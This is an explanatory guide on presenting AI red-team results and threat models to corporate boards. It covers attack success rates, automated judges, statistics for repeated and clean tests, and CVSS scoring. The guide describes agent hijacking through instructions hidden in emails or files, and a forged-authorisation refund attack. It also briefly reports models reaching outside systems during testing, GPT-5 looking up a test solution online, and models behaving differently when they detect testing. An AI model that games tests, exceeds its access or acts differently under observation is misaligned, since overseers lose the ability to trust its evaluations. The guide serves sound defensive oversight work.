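# Communicating AI Red-Team and Threat-Model Findings to Boards and Risk Committees

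## Who has to act on AI risk findings, and what they decide

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence have specialists test whether they can make it do harmful things, such as leak private data, help a criminal or take unauthorised actions. Some of the results go to the board of directors, which is responsible for the company as a whole and can hold back a product. Reporting these results in a form directors can use is a new practice that borrows from cybersecurity reporting, auditing and research on how people understand risk.

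Testers report a rate, such as an attack working in 15% of attempts, or a label such as "high severity". Directors have to decide whether to launch, launch with conditions, delay, pay for a fix or stop, and they can't make that choice from the 15% figure alone. Launching may be sensible if each successful attack costs the company a few dollars and staff can reverse it, but probably isn't if a single success exposes every patient's medical file. To get from the rate to a decision, somebody has to work out who would attack, what they would gain, who would suffer and how much a safeguard would help. If testers and managers don't do this work, it falls to directors, who are usually worse placed to do it.

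### The basic terms

To see how the main terms fit together, suppose a retailer wants its website to have an AI assistant that can answer customers' questions and issue refunds.

*Red-teaming* means attacking or provoking a system to find out how it fails. Here the retailer pays two people to spend a week trying to talk the assistant into refunding goods that nobody bought. They work from a *threat model*, a description of who could cause harm, by what steps, with what resources and to whom. In this one, a fraudster with a free account and no technical skill pastes a fake authorisation from a manager into the chat, collects a refund from the retailer and repeats the trick from other accounts. A *finding* is one result of testing or analysis, together with the evidence for it. In this case the fake authorisation produced a refund in 30 of 200 attempts, and the testers kept the transcripts.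 The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's aim, is 15%.

A *safeguard* is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less serious. The retailer might require an employee to approve every refund above $50. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Fraudsters can still collect refunds of $50 or less, perhaps many times. *Risk appetite* is the amount and kind of risk the board has said it will accept. The retailer's directors might tolerate refund fraud of up to half a percent of the assistant's sales, but no disclosure of one customer's details to another.

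The board must decide whether the residual risk falls within its appetite. It can't decide this from the 15% success rate, because the testers measured that rate before the $50 limit existed, and they counted successful attempts, whereas the directors set their risk limit in money. Somebody has to test again with the safeguard in place, then estimate how often real fraudsters would try and how much they would take.

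### What boards and committees do

Management, meaning the chief executive and the people who report to them, runs the company. Managers build or buy the AI system, commission the tests, fix the flaws and make most launch decisions. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves strategy and large spending, sets the risk appetite and checks that management stays within it. Most directors do this part-time, at a handful of meetings a year, and depend on the papers management sends them.

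In a foreword to the *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight*, published by the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), Nick Andersen of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA describes the board's power over priorities and investment and argues that directors don't need to be technologists to use it. On this view, choosing between technical fixes is management's job, while directors should ask whether the chosen fix worked and how anyone knows.

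Boards hand detailed work to committees of a few directors, who report back to the rest. An audit committee oversees the accounts, the internal controls behind them, and the internal and external auditors. A risk committee compares the company's main risks with one another and with its risk appetite. Large US banks must have a risk committee. Many other companies don't have one, and their audit committees take on risks that have little to do with accounting. Pat Niemann of the accounting firm EY reviewed the 2025 public disclosures of Fortune 100 companies and found that around 40% had given at least one committee responsibility for AI, up from 11% a year earlier. This was usually the audit committee. For cybersecurity, the audit committee's share was 78%. Companies tended to describe the AI work in more detail when they had given it to another committee, such as one for technology or for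 nominations and governance, but disclosure is only indirect evidence of how well a committee does the work. Because the audit committee usually has responsibility for AI, the first board member to read an AI test result is most likely a director whose main committee work is financial reporting.

### Boards of companies that build frontier models

The boards of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can in principle decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. In practice, who makes that decision varies by company.

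OpenAI's arrangement is more explicit. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the nonprofit that controls the commercial company, can overrule that decision. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement by which the state accepted OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can require mitigation measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security questions, the committee's members and the commercial company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The commercial company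 also has an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors, so the same test result could matter to two committees with different remits.

The power to delay predates the agreement. OpenAI (2025) had already described it in an update for the Paris AI summit that February. The committee has also used it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it "formally requested a delay of models" twice. Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. This may be the more useful part of the testimony for anyone who prepares findings, because directors who lack the evidence they need can delay a launch without deciding against it.

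The coalition doubts that a committee of part-time directors can do this work without its own staff, and it found no public sign that the committee has any. This is only weak evidence that there are none, especially since a law professor told Stokel-Walker that such companies do not have to publish much about their governance.

It is harder to tell how power is divided at Anthropic. A trust with places for five trustees, none with a financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders control the general shareholder vote, which fills the other three seats. Stokel-Walker reports that it is not clear from the company's share prospectus who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law could recall no explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. Testers in that position need to find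 out whether directors will be asked to decide on a finding or only be informed of it, because a paper that asks for a decision has to set out options.

### Boards of organisations that buy or deploy AI

A hospital, bank or retailer that buys an AI system cannot retrain the model and often cannot inspect it. Its directors may receive the developer's test results, but those describe the model in general, not the installation the buyer has connected to its own records and payment systems. The buyer's board can still decide whether to use AI for a task at all, what data and systems the AI may reach, which actions need a person's approval, and when to switch it off. In practice, only the largest of these decisions reach the board, and managers make the rest within limits the board has set.

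| Choice | Board of a frontier developer | Board of a buyer or deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Release the model | Put the system into use |
| Launch with conditions | Restrict access to vetted customers; require extra monitoring | Limit the data and actions open to the system; require staff approval |
| Delay | Hold the release until further tests are complete | Wait for evidence from the supplier or for the buyer's own tests |
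| Fund a fix | Pay for new safeguards, stronger security or more testers | Pay for tests of the installation and for staff to review its actions |
| Stop | Halt or withdraw the model | Cancel the project, switch the system off or change supplier |

A developer's directors also have to think about the harm anyone, anywhere, could do with the model, while a deployer's directors mostly need to know how one installation could harm their customers, their staff and the organisation itself. Some of the deployer's risk comes from AI that its board never considered. Niemann cites a survey of US employees in which 78% used AI tools at the office and 58% admitted to giving sensitive company information to language models.

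### The duty of oversight

Directors also have a legal reason to want evidence they can follow. Many large US companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, where the duty of oversight goes back to the 1996 *Caremark* decision. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they don't learn of risks that need their attention.

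Either way, a shareholder has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. Most such claims fail, but the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed past an early challenge in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Shareholders brought that case after contaminated ice cream from the company Blue Bell killed three people. They alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no routine requiring managers to report to it on food safety. In 2022, a court dismissed a similar claim over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. The shareholders alleged that the full board had gone about two years without discussing cybersecurity, but the court ruled that poor oversight did not amount to bad faith.

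The Delaware duty therefore requires only that a reporting channel exist and that directors not knowingly ignore what comes through it. A committee that receives attack rates and colour codes it cannot interpret would probably meet this duty, even though the reports would leave it no better informed.

The European Union's NIS2 Directive is a cybersecurity law for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It sets out the duties of management bodies in advance, whereas Delaware judges ask afterwards whether directors acted in bad faith. Management bodies must approve the organisation's measures against cybersecurity risk, oversee how staff carry them out and take training, and national law must allow them to be held liable for breaches. NACD counts the directive among the changes that have turned board oversight of cybersecurity from good practice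 into a matter of legal compliance. The directive applies to AI only where the security of networks and information systems is at stake, so it covers an attacker tricking an AI agent into opening a customer database but not a model treating loan applicants unfairly.

### The White House accord of September 2026

In the United States the most direct recent statement about boards and frontier AI is a voluntary one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises. It followed a run of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached outside systems during testing. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

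- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
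- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement, receives reports from the control teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. The board committee's listed tasks are to oversee, receive reports and see that problems get fixed. They do not include the power to halt a release, which OpenAI's committee has.

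The administration's AI task force set deadlines on 3 December 2026, after meeting the companies. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on boards is softer. Each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, convene its committee on 31 January and meet every deadline, but its directors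 may well have no audit result to review.

Companies that only buy AI made no commitments under the accord. But Duball notes that litigation is a growing business risk for them, and that without concrete rules it is hard to say how liability would be divided between developer and deployer.

### How much attention boards give to AI

Estimates of how many boards discuss AI depend on the survey question. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), more than 62% of respondents reported setting aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI. The survey covered more than 200 public company directors, all of them NACD members. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) gives a much lower figure because it uses a stricter measure, whether AI is discussed at every meeting. Its 26% comes from a global survey of 772 board members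 and executives. Both figures can be true, since plenty of boards discuss AI once or twice a year.

Agenda time is a weak measure of oversight. NACD adds that few boards have taken steps to assess AI risks or to write AI into their committees' responsibilities. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* previews the firm's 2026 survey of corporate directors, in which 71% named AI as the board capability most in need of strengthening.

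Surveys give only indirect evidence of what directors think of the risk reporting they get from management. Corporate Board Member (2026) and the Diligent Institute surveyed over 200 serving directors of public companies in the autumn of 2025. A January 2026 release on Business Wire, apparently about the same survey, reports that 47% thought more frequent and structured risk discussions by the full board would most improve their oversight. This need not mean they were dissatisfied with management's papers. Corporate Board Member's *New Research*, also from 2026, bears more closely on the reporting itself. Only about 12% of directors described their meetings as mostly forward-looking, and most of the rest described a balance or a tilt towards reports on the past. Yet 73% were quite or very confident that their board could oversee the risks ahead. These are directors' opinions of their own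 boards. Their confidence could be well founded, or it could come from never having seen a report good enough to show them what the others left out.

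## What a red-team result or a threat model establishes

An attack success rate depends on the test as well as on the AI system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists four things besides the model that determine it: how the testers try to elicit harm, how they score the responses, which threat model they work from and how they choose what to try. Before anyone bases a forecast or recommendation on the 15% from the retailer's test, they need to know how the testers arrived at it.

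### The facts behind an attack success rate

The reported success rate depends heavily on what the testers counted as a success. If the retailer's testers had counted every promise of a refund, including promises the payment system never carried out, they would have reported a higher rate for the same assistant.

An average success rate across different attacks can hide differences in how often each succeeds and how much damage it would do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports that the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five tasks. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to send out the user's largest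 files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The data theft succeeded less often than most of the other tasks, but CAISI argued that companies should still guard against it because a single success would do so much damage.

Red-team tests sometimes use requests that are barely harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests written for an earlier study to violate AI companies' usage policies. That study had reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Tests of dangerous skills can also mislead. When CAISI read the transcripts of models attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises,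 it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, which a scorer that checks only the final answer would record as hacking skill.

Testers also have to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Large tests produce too many responses for people to read, so testers often use an *automated judge*, a second AI model that labels each response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. But people had labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the near-chance result applies to a difficult subset of responses.

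Automated judges can also miss successful attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses, most chosen because the automated judge had been inconsistent or had given no verdict. The person counted 494 breaches and the judge 402. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recently published judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same models. Because automated judges can make large errors in both directions, their success rates need a human check on a sample of verdicts, including some attempts marked as failures.

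The attackers' skill, time and knowledge of the system matter at least as much. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gives the sort of detail a reader needs: seven expert testers spent 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked. A strategy counted if it worked against any of several models by either of two delivery methods, so the overall success rate of 13% isn't the rate for any one model or delivery method.

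A red-team result can change greatly when testers put more effort into attacking a particular system. CAISI's strongest standard attack hijacked its test agent 11% of the time. After testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute developed attacks specifically for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time. The model dates from 2024, so neither figure describes current systems, but a board that had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated its exposure to a determined attacker.

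A red-team result also depends on how the testers' instructions are worded. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single sentence to several hundred words. They then had one AI model launch 22,500 attacks on five models, including itself, and varied only the attacker's instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). The result for examples is less certain than the result for harm type, because the five instruction templates also differed in other ways. AI carried out all the attacks, so human testers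 might respond differently to the instructions.

Lastly, the safeguards in the test have to match the safeguards in use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises many exercises for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it. A supplier's attack success rate for a bare model may overstate the risk to a retailer whose staff approve large refunds. It may understate the risk if the retailer has connected the model to a payment system that the supplier never tested.

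### Repeated attempts

Most attackers can try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are *independent*, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

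If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50). At the retailer's 15%, a fraudster who tries ten times has an 80% chance of getting at least one refund. An assistant that resists 98% of attacks can therefore still be likely to fail against a patient attacker.

Attempts are often not independent, which can make the formula very inaccurate. CAISI repeated its five hijacking tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one success in 25 would have been almost certain. Presumably some attacks hardly ever worked.

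Two systems with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how often repeated attempts succeed. Suppose that in one system every customer account has a 2% chance of being compromised on each independent attempt. In another, one account in fifty is compromised on the first attempt and the rest never are. Both have an average success rate of 2%, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts on a randomly chosen account succeeds is 64% in the first system and 2% in the second. If attempts are independent but have different chances of success, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is one minus the product of their chances of failure: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ).

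An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. A company can lower the chance of success by suspending an account after three suspicious requests, which prevents most of the 50 attempts. The best evidence therefore comes from a test in which attackers make repeated attempts with those account limits in force.

By the same arithmetic, a small test can miss a failure that appears soon after launch. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. They estimated each test query's chance of producing a harmful answer, then used the highest of those chances to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts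 were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that later queries resemble the ones in the test and that attackers don't adapt.

### Comparing two rates

Boards often see two rates side by side, for two suppliers or for one system before and after a fix. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that to compare them, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the test must measure those quantities accurately.

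They show that an earlier study did not meet the first condition. The study reported that one attack method succeeded 89% of the time and a rival method 31%. For the higher-scoring method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and scored the most promising one. For the rival, they generated only one response. If each response had just a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 was harmful. Much of the gap could therefore have come from the difference in the number of tries.

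The second condition can fail even when two tests use the same judge. If the judge's errors are the same for every response from a system, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose attacks on systems A and B both succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. On A, it catches 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On B, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A director would naturally prefer A, although the two are equally vulnerable. Testers can only detect the judge's uneven errors by checking its verdicts separately for each system.

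A comparison before and after a fix is easier to trust, provided the attacks, instructions, judge and number of attempts stay the same. But it shows only how well the fix stops the old attacks. Attackers will adapt to the new safeguard, and CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% suggests that testers need a chance to adapt too. A board should ideally see results for both the old attacks and the adapted ones.

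### What a successful attack shows

Red-teaming is best at showing that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof". If testers reproduce a fraudulent refund and keep the transcript, they have proof that the assistant can issue one. That is enough for some decisions, such as when a hospital board will not tolerate the release of a single patient's file and so doesn't need a precise failure rate before it asks for a fix.

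The share of successful attempts is a poor guide to how often the failure will happen in use, because testers go looking for failures. The retailer's testers attempted fraud all 200 times, whereas most customers want to know where their parcel is. To estimate how common the failure will be, the retailer would also need to know how many people will try to cheat the assistant, how often and how well, and a red team has no special knowledge of that.

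Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. The prompts within a set resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. This is unsurprising, since most users are not attackers, and Kaur notes that it doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks. Measuring that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

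Large red-team competitions find more failures. CAISI helped analyse one in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. The participants found at least one successful attack against every model. A director can conclude that switching to another of the 13 models would not remove the risk, but still can't tell from the results how many hijackings to expect in a year.

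### What a clean result shows

If testers try 60 independent attacks and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, or one attack in 20, at 95% confidence. This follows from the *rule of three*, which puts the upper limit on the success rate after *n* independent failures at about 3/*n*. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

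The table applies the rule to larger tests and also shows the chance of a clean result when the true success rate is one attack in 1,000. Kaur gives the figures for 520 and 2,100 attempts, the sizes of two public test sets.

| Attempts, none successful | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Chance of this clean result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 94% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
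| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% |

A clean result can be strong evidence against a common failure but almost none against a rare one. If 1% of attacks worked, 520 attempts would produce no successes only about 0.5% of the time, so Kaur rejects the view that such tests are meaningless. To rule out a success rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, testers would need roughly 300,000 clean attempts. When a harm is that rare and also catastrophic, Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for bigger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

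A red-team result holds only for attacks like those the testers tried. Sixty failed attempts with the forged manager's note limit how often that attack is likely to work, but not how often an attack nobody thought of would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that published defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. On one selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and human testers, taken together, succeeded every time.

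The rule also requires the 60 attempts to be independent, and they may not be, because testers often write a few attacks and reword each one many times. Statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of rewordings in each group and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. If the 60 attempts were six attacks with ten wordings each, and *ρ* were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The 60 attempts would then count as about 32 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 5% to roughly 9%. This correction is approximate, but ignoring the problem would produce a larger error. Kaur counts it as one trial when an expert sends 100 messages and adjusts each based on the last.

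The unit of measurement also matters when some attacks succeed. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

How well a failed search supports a claim of safety depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose a red team would break 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break yours, the odds that yours is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team would instead break 85% of acceptable systems, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. Kaur uses these invented rates to show that a high success rate does not by itself make a test informative.

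Testers can measure part of this with a *positive control*, which means running the same procedure on a system they know has the flaw and recording how often they find it. Kaur writes that AI developers routinely have suitable models but almost never report the result. Even a good control can overstate how well the test works, since some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

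### Threat models as chains of steps

An attack success rate usually covers one step on the way to harm, and a threat model sets out the others. Under the standard in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), it should name the initial threat, the conditions it needs, the events that follow in causal order, the points where a safeguard may work or fail, and the final harm. Analysts can then estimate the expected number of harmful events in a year:

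attackers × attempts per attacker × P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) …

Estimating the chance of step 2 "given step 1" can change the result considerably, because an attacker skilled enough for the first step is probably better than average at the second. If three steps each have a 50% chance of success and are independent, an attacker completes all three 12.5% of the time. If the same half of attackers succeeded at every step, the figure would be 50%, and multiplying the average success rates would understate the risk fourfold.

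Tests often inform very few of the steps in a threat model. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) described a criminal attack on a large company in six parts: the number of criminal groups, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that a deceptive email gets them in, the chance that they then create and install working malware, the chance that they then reach their goal, and the damage. In this pilot they estimated only the malware step, by showing cybersecurity experts tasks from Cybench and asking how likely a group would be to succeed with help from a model that could solve each one.

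The experts started from a 25% chance without AI and raised it to 30–35% for the models of early 2025, an estimate that is now out of date. Only seven experts answered every question, their answers varied widely, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. So even the one step backed by test evidence depended on how a handful of people interpreted the test.

A larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covered nine kinds of cyberattack. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance that an attacker would complete a step. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree.

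The retailer's threat model, with invented estimates, has the same weakness:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters who try in a year | 200 (could be 20 to 2,000) | Judged: the fraud team's estimate |
| Attempts by each | 10 | Judged: the fraud team's estimate |
| Assistant issues a refund, given an attempt | 15% (11% to 21%) | Tested: 30 of 200 attempts, before the $50 limit |
| Money leaves before staff cancel the refund, given that the assistant issued it | 80% | Inferred: records of ordinary refunds |

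Multiplying the main estimates gives 240 fraudulent refunds a year. Given the sampling uncertainty in the tested step, the total could be anywhere from roughly 180 to 340. Given the uncertainty about the number of fraudsters, it could be anywhere from 24 to 2,400. Another week of red-teaming would narrow the smaller range, so the retailer would probably learn more by asking other retailers how many such frauds they see.

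The last column separates evidence from opinion. "Tested" means that someone measured the step on this system and noted any difference from the version the company will launch. "Inferred" means that the evidence comes from a different system or activity. "Judged" means that somebody estimated it, and the table should say who. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) likewise asks assessors to record their evidence, reasoning and assumptions as they estimate each step. When the retailer tests again with the $50 limit in place, it can replace only one row.

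A threat model also covers only the routes its authors thought of. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that specifying individual paths will miss some that an expert's overall judgement might have included. A low risk total for forged authorisations does not show that the risk from a dishonest employee is low. Boards have no standard method to hold their staff to. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reported no consensus on what the state of the art is, although the European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for state-of-the-art methods.

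### Questions for the testers

Whoever has to explain a finding to the board can put these questions to the people who produced it:

- What exactly counted as a success? Did the harm itself occur, or only a step towards it?
- Who or what judged the attempts? How often did people agree when they checked a sample from this system?
- How many attempts did you make, and how many succeeded? Is the rate per attempt, or per target after several attempts?
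- How many different attacks did you try, leaving out rewordings?
- Who were the attackers, how long did they have, and what did they know about the system and its defences?
- What instructions did they work from, and which harms did those instructions leave out?
- Which version did you test, with which safeguards on? What will be different at launch?
- Did the attackers have time to adapt to the present safeguards?
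- What happens when an attacker keeps trying, and what would stop them?
- If nothing worked, how high could the true rate still be? Have you shown that the same method finds a flaw you know is there?
- If you are comparing two rates, what differed between the tests apart from the system or the fix?
- Which steps of the threat model did you test, which did you infer and which did somebody judge? Which estimate would change the total most if it were wrong?
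- Which other routes to the same harm have you not examined?

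## Severity scores and heat maps: how they are made and where they mislead

Somebody usually shortens a finding before it reaches directors. The retailer's 30 fraudulent refunds in 200 attempts may appear in the board paper as "high", or as a dot in the yellow part of a coloured grid. The label comes from software security and the grid from general risk management. Researchers have shown where both go wrong, which matters for AI because some AI scales build on them.

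### How a flaw gets a score out of 10

Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns the system and released version 4.0 in November 2023. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), an analyst describes a flaw by choosing a value for each of 11 *base metrics*. Five concern the difficulty of the attack:

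- whether the attacker can work over the internet or has to be near the machine;
- which built-in defences the attacker must get round;
- whether the attack depends on conditions such as lucky timing;
- what access the attacker needs beforehand;
- whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link.

The other six concern the damage. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability as high, low or none, first for the system with the flaw and then for any other systems. A calculator turns the 11 choices into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 count as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical.

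The numbers behind the calculator come from expert opinion. An analyst can combine the values of the metrics, including some optional ones, in about 15 million ways. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the group in charge of the standard sorted these combinations into 270 sets. Experts compared the sets with one another, and the group ranked them with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rank players by their results. Five of the group's 30 or more members marked where they thought each severity band should end, and the group averaged their answers. It then spread the ranked sets across the scores available in each band.

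A CVSS score ranks flaws by severity. A flaw that scores 9.0 isn't twice as bad as one that scores 4.5, and the average of several scores has no clear meaning. Five people chose the line between 8.9 and 9.0, which separates high from critical. If company policy sends only critical flaws to the board, that line can determine whether the board sees a finding.

### Why the base score doesn't measure risk

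FIRST tells users not to assess risk from the base score alone. The score describes a reasonable worst case on a system with no extra protection, so it is the same for every company that has the flaw. The *threat* metric adjusts the score for whether anyone has a working attack, and the *environmental* metrics adjust it for the company's own defences and how much the company depends on the system.

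CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* works through the example of a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device. Its base score is 9.3, or critical. If a firewall keeps outsiders away from the device, the score falls to 8.7. If an intrusion prevention system also blocks the known attack, it falls to 7.7. A board that saw only the base score would think the flaw more severe than it is for a company with these protections.

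If nobody fills in the threat metric, the calculator scores the flaw as if attackers already have a working exploit, although according to CVSS SIG only 3% to 5% of publicly catalogued flaws have known exploits. Suppliers usually provide only base scores, because they can't know how each customer has set up the product.

FIRST considers the fully adjusted score "much closer" to risk, but it still leaves out much of what directors care about. FIRST lists the number of customers affected, the money lost, legal requirements and damage to reputation as outside the standard. A flaw that costs $50 each time someone exploits it can have the same score as one that costs $5,000.

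Scoring the forged authorisation this way would also lose most of the retailer's test result, because CVSS has no metric for a success rate. The nearest metric, which covers conditions such as lucky timing, has two values, none and present. An attack that works 15% of the time could well get the same value as one that works 80% of the time. The fraudster's free account would count as no access, since anyone can open one.

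FIRST asks anyone who publishes a CVSS score to show which metrics went into it. "CVSS-B" means base metrics only, and "CVSS-BTE" means base, threat and environmental metrics. A director who sees a bare "9.3" in a paper should ask which metrics it includes.

### How far trained raters disagree

FIRST intends a CVSS score to be the same whoever assigns it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this with 196 people who used CVSS version 3.1 at work. Each rated four flaws. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% recorded the attack as coming over the network and 30% as local. For one in Adobe Acrobat, about 40% chose network and 60% local. Another flaw let an attacker plant code in a web page that would run whenever somebody opened the page, and 58% answered that the victim had to take part in the attack, while 42% answered that the victim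 did not. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, agreement on that question was 0.02.

Raters were also inconsistent over time. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed their severity rating for at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed.

The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, because the researchers chose metrics that experienced raters had already called difficult. They also chose the less consistently rated flaws for the repeat test. But several of the flaws belong to the most common and damaging types, so the difficulty isn't limited to rare flaws. Version 4.0 has since dropped the metric that caused some of the worst disagreement and added a third option for describing the victim's part in an attack. The study came too early to show whether these changes helped.

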